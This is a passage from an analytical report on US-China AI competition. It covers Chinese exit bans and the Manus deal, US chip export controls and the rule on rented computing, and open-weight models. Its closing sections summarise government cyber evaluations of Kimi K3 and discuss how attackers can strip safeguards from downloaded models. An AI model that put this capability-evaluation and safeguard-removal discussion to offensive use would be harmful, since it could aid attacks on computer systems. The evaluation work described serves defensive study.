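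- The police have detained the person for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. Immigration authorities can then impose a ban of six months to three years.
- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. A central government department or the person's provincial government can impose a ban of the same length, starting from the person's return.
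- The person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another central department decides, and the article sets no limit on how long the ban can last.

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must normally tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban and how to challenge it. The authority may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so someone could first learn of a ban at the airport.

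The third ground matters most to AI researchers. The Chinese text names no industry and requires a violation, but some accounts make it broader. Prior, for example, writes that the rules specifically target people in batteries, rare earths and AI, and that expertise alone can be enough for a ban. Mondaq's legal commentary, *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841*, concludes that officials may not use this ground against someone merely because of their job or employer. On that reading, the regulation can't be the legal basis for making AI executives or their children ask permission to travel.

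But officials may not need the new regulation to stop people from leaving. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) points out that an older law already lets the government stop any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving the country. The new regulation adds a specific link to technology exports. In an official interview published by Xinhua, the state news agency, the departments responsible named the illegal transfer of technology abroad as one of the problems it addresses. The government insists, including in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. But Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials define national security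 so broadly that people could easily face bans without even the promised procedural protections.

The range of violations may also grow. In October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of some language models and AI agents, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). If the proposal becomes law, an engineer who takes a restricted model to a foreign employer could break the new export rule and become subject to an exit ban. The draft has large exceptions, and Chinese companies could still, for instance, sell foreigners access to their models over the internet. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* reports that there is no detailed guidance yet on how officials will apply the exit ban.

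China also uses incentives to attract researchers. The Qiming Plan offers salaries and grants, and in October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology. Applicants do not need a job offer or an invitation from a Chinese organisation, whereas the American H-1B requires an employer. But Chinese citizens abroad, who are by far the most likely recruits, do not need a visa to return.

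### The Manus case

The Manus case shows how Beijing can combine its power over companies with its power over people. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in Beijing in 2022. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks with little human help, and it raised money from the American investment firm Benchmark. In July it moved its headquarters and staff to Singapore. Prior explains the move partly as a way around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. On 29 December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

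Chambers' *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots Jurisdiction in the Meta Manus Transaction* explains that the deal's buyer was an American company and its public-facing seller was Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. of Singapore. Chinese authorities still saw a company with Chinese roots that had moved its technology and team out of their reach before selling them. State media accused it of having "washed" off its origins to escape supervision.

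In March 2026, while officials were reviewing the purchase, they reportedly barred two co-founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from leaving China. This was six months before the new exit regulation took effect, further evidence that the government already had the power it wanted. On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks banned the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The official announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), this ban was probably the first publicly reported one on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that date from 2021.

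A Chinese order could not by itself force Meta, a Delaware company, to sell Manus, a Singaporean one. But Meta was buying Manus's team as well as its product, and two of the team's leaders could not leave China. That probably gave Beijing more leverage than its legal claim over the shares did, although no one involved has said so publicly. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that earlier shareholders, including Tencent, bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, and that it became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge.

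In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. A source told the newspaper that the authorities had lifted the travel limits on both founders, and Xiao was in Singapore when Manus launched its second version in September. The company's overseas headquarters are still in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, and its owners are now mainly Chinese. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society warns against concluding that Beijing's intervention doubled the company's worth, because a valuation on paper isn't comparable with a cash offer.

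The outcome was close to ideal for Beijing, which kept the team, the ownership and many of the new jobs. A person close to the acquisition told Lianhe Zaobao that the handling of the case could serve as a model for others. It is less clear what the order prevented. Lee notes that Manus has no large model of its own and mainly makes other companies' models more useful. Meta also had four months between the announcement and the order to study how Manus worked, and its staff would still know anything they had learned after the shares were returned. The wider effect depends on what other founders learn from the case. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, published the commentary *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI* to reassure companies that they may still expand abroad. A founder who hopes to sell to an American buyer eventually might instead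 conclude that it is safer to start the company outside China.

### The NeurIPS dispute

Researchers sometimes lose access to one another without a government ordering it. NeurIPS itself wrote the March 2026 clause against papers from sanctioned organisations, and withdrew it after the China Computer Federation and others began a boycott. Similarly, in 2019 IEEE, a large professional association for engineers, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. IEEE reversed the decision within days, but the China Computer Federation had already suspended some of its cooperation with IEEE.

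The NeurIPS clause made little sense as a way to protect secrets. Researchers submit papers because they want everyone to read them, and they can post rejected papers online. Excluding Huawei's papers would have stopped Americans from discussing them with their authors, but it would not have kept American research from Huawei. The Chinese boycott had a similar flaw, because it deprived Chinese researchers of contacts and credit without withholding any technology. Both sides treated the conference as a privilege to withdraw, although conferences mainly spread work that participants have already decided to publish.

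### When restriction helps the rival

A country that turns away a foreign researcher may prevent a leak, but it loses the person's work and may hand it to a rival. Let *v* be the value of that work to the United States and *w* its value to China. Let *q* be the chance that the researcher joins a Chinese laboratory after being turned away, and let *ℓ* be the average loss from leaks if the researcher is let in. Turning the researcher away improves the American position relative to China only if

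*ℓ* > *v* + *q* × *w*.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth the same in either country and half of those turned away go to China. To justify turning researchers away, the average loss from leaks would then have to be one and a half times the total value of a researcher's work.

Sheehan told KrASIA that no one can tell what share of people engage in economic espionage. He still found it hard to imagine that the losses from espionage match the gains from Chinese researchers' work, since by his estimate they do a quarter to a third of American AI research. Metz and Tan report that seven of the first 11 people Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab were born in China. Researchers in the United States and China have also written more AI papers together since 2018 than those in any other pair of countries, so American companies learn from Chinese partners too.

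Sheehan's comparison is persuasive for the average researcher but less so for the few with access to the most valuable secrets. A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model could do more damage than many years of good research could repair. This is a reason to guard the weights, which reduces *ℓ* without giving up *v* and also protects against people whom a visa rule would never catch. Metz and Tan say the fear of theft by Chinese nationals is not unfounded and give the example of a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages in 2023. But refusing visas to Chinese researchers would not have prevented that break-in. Simon similarly accepts that theft is a real concern, but he wants tighter controls at universities only in a few sensitive fields and openness in the rest.

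Hostility can drive researchers away even without a formal rule. In October 2025 Yao Shunyu (not the Tencent scientist of the same name) wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat. He stayed in the United States, so the country lost nothing. But a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told KrASIA, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." That option is the largest change since the China Initiative began. In 2018 a researcher who left the United States usually gave up the chance to work on the best models. Now that researcher can join a company perhaps half a year behind, which raises *q* and increases the loss from each exclusion.

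China's exit limits may help its companies keep a few valuable people, but they also make it riskier for researchers abroad to return. People whom officials consider important need approval to leave, so a returning researcher becomes more likely to need it as their career advances. Those with a partner or child in California have the most to lose. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may respond by going abroad earlier, before officials put them on a list. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled people to do more harm than limits on money. In remarks to the German broadcaster DW, reported by Prior, she said a company can't easily replace an engineer "who cannot board a plane".

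So far this is mostly prediction. China's retention rate rose strongly up to 2025, and the recruiters who reported more moves from the United States spoke in April 2026, a month before the approval requirement became public. Xiao Hong said that Manus received more than a thousand applications within a day of launching its second version, so his travel ban does not seem to have deterred everyone. Experienced researchers with good jobs abroad are the most likely to be deterred, but they are few and rarely disclose the offers they turn down.

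## Controls on chips and rented computing power

Since October 2022, the United States has relied mainly on chip controls to slow China, because officials can count chips more easily than they can track know-how and only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Each version of the rules has left Chinese companies some way to get computing power, and a later version has tried to close it. The latest, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as well as chips they buy.

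### How the United States controls and rates chips

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. American law still covers them, because its "foreign direct product" rules apply to goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology or equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which of these goods need an export licence and who gets one.

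The bureau rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, which gives the same rating. Multiplying by the bit length lets the bureau compare chips whose makers quote speeds for numbers of different bit lengths.

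### How each rule led to the next

The October 2022 rules limited sales of advanced chips, transactions for supercomputers and exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. A chip needed a licence only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its standard chips but had slower links. Slower links hinder training because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower links and trained their V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

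In October 2023 the bureau replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The new test also catches small chips that a buyer could combine to replace a large one. To stop China from buying through intermediaries, the bureau extended the licence requirement to 43 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that the requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies. In 2023 the press already expected changes at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

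Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new limits with a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. This made it poor for training large models, but its fast memory made it good for running them, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory itself, a component that Chinese chip designers also need for their own products.

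The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen allies could buy without limit, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed To Protect American* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). These limits would have restricted renting indirectly, since a data centre in Malaysia can't rent out chips it isn't allowed to import.

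The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also restricted the export of the most advanced closed models' weights. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). It would therefore have covered Grok 4, which took about five times as many operations to train. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and would probably have been refused unless the weights were going to one of the allies. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained on American chips.

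The Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals it, so American export law no longer has a control specifically for model weights. The repeal changes little in practice. Even if the licence requirement had been enforced, it could only have stopped companies from knowingly sending weights abroad, and would not have prevented theft.

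President Trump's chip policy has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China by requiring a licence. It reversed the decision in July, after lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, officially because of security concerns.

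In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% fee, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) turned this into a rule the following month. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second now qualify for case-by-case review if the exporter meets certain conditions, whereas the bureau previously presumed that it would refuse a licence. At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips of the same class, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Within nine months, the government had gone from blocking the H20 to considering licences for the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP.

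Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips that they were not able to buy. A data centre in Malaysia would buy the hardware, and a laboratory in Beijing would send code and data to the centre over the internet and download the trained weights. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the bureau warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military use. The bureau did not ban the practice outright.

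### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP (National Law Review, 2026). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or one of about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes. Chips count together if they are in one data centre, or in several that share work over a network, so dividing a training run between linked sites does not avoid the limit.

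Suppliers have to find out how a data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre won't or can't say, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks also cover the customers' own customers. Suppose a Singaporean company rents chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the Chinese company's use counts towards the limit, and would also count if the Singaporean company only supplied it with a model.

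The chips remain controlled after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, the bureau treats this as a new transfer that needs its permission. This applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and to foreign data centres run by American companies. To continue, centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027.

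The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments monthly. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, but the bureau presumes that it will approve them, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The bureau may add more countries, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

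The rule also deals with chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. In 2024 analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei was already on the Entity List. Factories now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is harmless if its designer is Chinese. They also need a licence to ship certain chips for any designer that the bureau has not approved or authorised. Even designers in a friendly country like Israel can't qualify as "authorised", so those without existing approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

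The main exemption is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. It does not cover anything that generates text, images or software. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by stating that operators serving ranking or recommendation systems need a licence after 90 days.

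The bureau will review applications for data centres case by case and is open to granting them, but it has not said how it will decide. In principle, a Chinese company can rent Nvidia's best chips abroad more easily than it can buy them, because the bureau still refuses direct sales of those chips by default.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold, using National Law Review's estimates. The last column applies the limits in the January 2026 rule.

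| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Could a direct sale to China get case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | No |

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so 758 of them together also exceed the threshold. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly a megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, the bureau had told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than ten megawatts.

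To see what a customer could train with that much hardware, assume that it uses 16-bit numbers, keeps the chips 40% busy with useful work and runs them for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second. The total is

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a tenth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. At the same rate, it would take 19 months to match the computation that went into Qwen3-Max and more than fifty years to match Grok 4's.

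The threshold still allows much useful work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company with 757 H100s could repeat that run in about five months without exceeding the threshold. It could also adapt an open-weight model, train a small one on a stronger model's answers, or run the small experiments that come before a large training run.

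Serving many customers is harder. A model that uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token needs about 80 billion operations per token, so the same chips could process at most about 320 billion tokens a day. ByteDance's Doubao processes more than 500 times as many. Under the rule, a Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power for research and modest products without the bureau's permission, but it needs permission to rent enough for a new flagship model or a large foreign customer base.

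### Doubts about the rule's reach

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule doesn't make clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If it applies to them combined, a large centre could serve one mid-sized Chinese client and few others, whereas under a separate threshold ten clients could each have 757 H100s in the same building. The rule also doesn't define the "significant volume" of computing power that obliges existing operators to get a licence by February.

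The rule's text also does not cover data centres inside the United States. Chips installed there have not been exported, so the new control does not apply to a Chinese company that rents them. American authorities can more easily see who uses a domestic data centre, but anyone who believes Chinese companies must not train on American chips at all would see this as a large gap.

The bureau may not have the legal power to enforce everything in the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. Mike Lawler, the Republican who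 introduced it, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access.

Yet the bureau now says that part of the restriction has existed since 2023. That year's rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now interprets this as having always included chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. The bureau encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A company that followed the earlier advice in good faith has strong grounds to object, and the dispute could end up in court. Meanwhile, many suppliers will probably turn away large Chinese customers to be safe.

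### How restricted chips still reach Chinese companies

Renting out computing power and smuggling chips are different problems, but one company can raise both. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed, based in Singapore, sells Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs officers to find out whether chips that Megaspeed's local subsidiary imported have left the country.

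The case became a political crisis in the autumn of 2026. The New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was passing information to Beijing, and Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to her. China denies the allegation. The US attorney general said the Justice Department had not established whether she was a spy, and Singapore says its investigation of her is unrelated to espionage, according to Voice of America. The scandal provides little evidence of how many chips reached China, but it exposed a dispute over the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. The bureau's announcement of the new rule describes it as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

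Nobody has published a reliable count of diverted chips. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, including procurement notices and construction contracts, and found plans and facilities worth over $3 billion that rely on restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes buildings and power supplies, and some of the plans may never go ahead. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell B300 chips to China, but Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that some were found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

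Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero in 2025. But customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). The figure doesn't show which products they bought or where they installed them.

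Shortly before the new rule, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That requirement fits the bureau's reading of the 2023 rule but is much looser than the new rule. A centre with 100,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's requirement while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, which is 65 times the new threshold.

### Chinese chips

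Chinese chips had reached 41% of the domestic market by 2025. American rules kept Nvidia's best products out of China, and Beijing discouraged companies from buying the weaker ones, so Chinese designers could gain share without making a better chip. Their market share therefore does not show that their chips had become nearly as good as Nvidia's.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C, which came into wide use in 2025, performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths of an H100's and less than a quarter of a B300's. Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity and adds parts that can fail.

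Huawei may have more difficulty with the quantity of its chips than with their quality. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them had been 910Cs, they would together have matched the performance of about 158,000 H100s. By then xAI alone had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at one site in Memphis. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. But its factories still lack the best lithography machines, and the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory make it harder to turn finished processors into working AI chips.

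The United States has also tried to limit the market for Huawei's chips. In May 2025 guidance, the bureau warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules. The warning can discourage companies in third countries, but the bureau has little power over Chinese companies that use Chinese chips at home.

### Whether the controls work

Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that they are short of computing power. They rent chips in other countries, accept the legal risk of using restricted ones and work hard on models that need less computation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The anonymous accounts of delays at Zhipu and Moonshot also suggest a shortage.

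The American advantage in compute, which Parrack puts at nine to one, is due to American companies having more money as well as to export controls. Stanford's AI Index counted $109 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out government funds and what large companies spend from their own revenue, such as the $70 billion that ByteDance may spend. Still, many Chinese startups could not have afforded an American-sized cluster even if Nvidia had been free to sell them one.

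Critics argue that the controls have helped Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Those customers find faults in Huawei's Ascend chips, write software for them and pay for the next design. This is probably true, but China was spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022 and would have continued without the controls. A larger market also takes years to produce better factories. The controls can therefore hold Chinese developers back now and make China less dependent on American chips later.

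The time lag between the two countries' models, which has stayed at around seven months on average, can't settle the argument. Define effective compute as the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and the follower always has 1/*k* as much, the follower's lag in months is

*L* = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*.

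The lag stays the same as long as *k* does, even though the absolute difference in compute grows every year. If the leader uses four times as much computation each year and its methods become three times as efficient, *g* is 12. A lag of seven months then means that *k* is about 4.3.

The lag could be seven months whether or not the controls worked. Suppose that without them China would have had half as much effective compute as the United States, and a lag of just over three months. The controls then raised *k* from 2 to 4.3 and added nearly four months. Alternatively, *k* would have been 4.3 anyway because Chinese companies had less money. In that case the controls had no net effect on the lag, because better methods and Chinese substitutes made up for the chips they took away.

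The first history seems closer to the truth, because companies that had fully replaced their missing chips would have little reason to rent abroad or delay a release. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though a few months is more plausible than a few years. The effect also comes late, since companies use chips for years after buying them. V3, for example, was trained mainly on hardware that the 2022 rule had allowed. For the same reason, the models of 2026 are weak evidence about the effect of the November rule, and perhaps also about the effect of the H200 sales that became possible in January.

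The controls may limit how widely China can use its models more than how good its best model is. A laboratory can reserve scarce chips for one important training run and save computation by adopting published methods. But when millions of people use the model, every answer takes computing power, and there is no single run to prioritize. A shortage would then mean slow service, high prices or limits on use, none of which affects benchmark scores.

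### Chips and rare earths as bargaining material

China's best response to the chip controls has been to restrict exports of rare earths, because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. New mines and refineries take years to build, so for now rare earths meet the conditions for an effective control about as well as advanced chips did in 2022. In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven of these metals. In October it announced much wider restrictions, which would have covered even some foreign products containing traces of Chinese rare earths. The United States had used a similar method to restrict chips made in Taiwan.

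Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of that month. China suspended the October restrictions for a year, and Washington suspended a new rule that extended its sanctions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the US suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. Each government had shown that it could disrupt the other's industry, which made both more cautious about adding controls.

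The Megaspeed affair shows how this caution affects enforcement. On 16 November Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on chip sales to the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. He said he understood both sides of the dispute between Commerce and the Treasury. The bureau issued its rule on rented computing the same day, as Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, said it went against the two countries' common understanding and promised "necessary measures".

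Washington may have timed the rule to give itself something to bargain with, or the scandal may have made further delay impossible. Either way, the administration can easily use the rule in negotiations. The bureau reviews applications case by case and has published no criteria, so the administration can approve more of them to please Beijing, or fewer to pressure it, without changing the text. Trump also continued to defend sales of less advanced chips, saying that day that "selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

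The drawback of this flexibility is that it gives Chinese laboratories good reason to make their software work on Huawei's chips, even if American chips are better and legally available. A laboratory planning next year's training run can't know whether the H200s it orders will arrive, or whether its data centre in Malaysia will get a licence.

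## Open-weight models and the reach of national rules

A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies one more reason to publish their models. Three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had outgrown its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). It published the model's weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), which lets companies with more chips run the model for their own customers. Anyone with enough hardware can now run Kimi K3 without dealing with Moonshot, so regulating AI developers does little to control how people use it.

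### Why a rule on developers loses force

Suppose a law requires American developers to stop their models from helping people break into computers. The developer of a closed model controls every copy. A regulator can order tests before release, ask for records of misuse, and make the developer strengthen a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model. If the developer refuses, a court can reach its offices and revenue.

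Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a comparable model. A hacker who can't get help from the American model can download the Chinese one and remove whatever safeguards it has. The law then no longer keeps the capability from that hacker, even though the American company still complies.

| What a government may want to do | Closed model, American developer | Open-weight model, Chinese developer |
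|---|---|---|
| Require tests before release | It can order the developer to run them | Only Beijing can easily order them |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can monitor all use | Hosts can monitor their customers, but nobody monitors private copies |
| Repair a weak safeguard | The developer can update it for everyone | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off | Websites can delete the file, but earlier downloads remain |
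| Limit use by businesses and public bodies | It can make rules for users | It can make rules for users |

The largest open-weight models are too big for most people to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits each the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them takes ten Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most people therefore use such a model through a hosting company, and a government can regulate hosts on its own territory. Large hosts are also easy to find. Moonshot's licence for its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a separate agreement with any company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

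A government can also tell banks or hospitals which models they may use, and refuse to buy products built on a particular model. But these rules mostly bind organisations that would have obeyed the law anyway. They don't stop a criminal group from renting ten chips in another country and running a restricted model there.

Foreign open-weight models weaken safety rules meant to keep a capability away from the public, but not rules that address dangers in a company's own systems. A law that makes OpenAI guard its weights, report accidents or keep its agents inside a test environment still serves its purpose when people can download a Chinese model, because that model doesn't make OpenAI's systems any safer or more dangerous.

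### The government test of Kimi K3

Safeguards on closed models achieve less as the best open-weight models get better at the tasks those safeguards block. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn software faults into exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. It uses 41 real faults found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the software or gaining the ability to read and change its memory. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

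The other test, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Faults taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41, on average |
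| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran with some safeguards switched off, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2.

The result on code execution is fairly firm. A model that fails 41 times out of 41 probably succeeds on fewer than 9% of similar faults, while the leading models succeed on about half. The single complete network attack is much harder to interpret, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

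Even a 10% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can try again. Seven attempts would give a 52% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give 90%. Attempts are also cheap. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In the simulation, however, nobody defends the network and alarms have no consequences. On a well-defended network, the first failure might alert the staff and make later attempts much less likely to work.

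The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks. On a harder set, it made progress but produced no verified solution. Kimi K3 seems able to carry out long attacks on weak systems, but not yet to finish the most difficult exploits.

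### How much time a safeguard buys

AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the period in which defenders can use a strong closed model before attackers can download a comparable one. Defenders can use this time to find and fix faults in their software. Safeguards on the closed model, such as a filter that blocks hacking requests, keep attackers from using it for hacking during this period, as long as they can't get round the filter or steal the weights.

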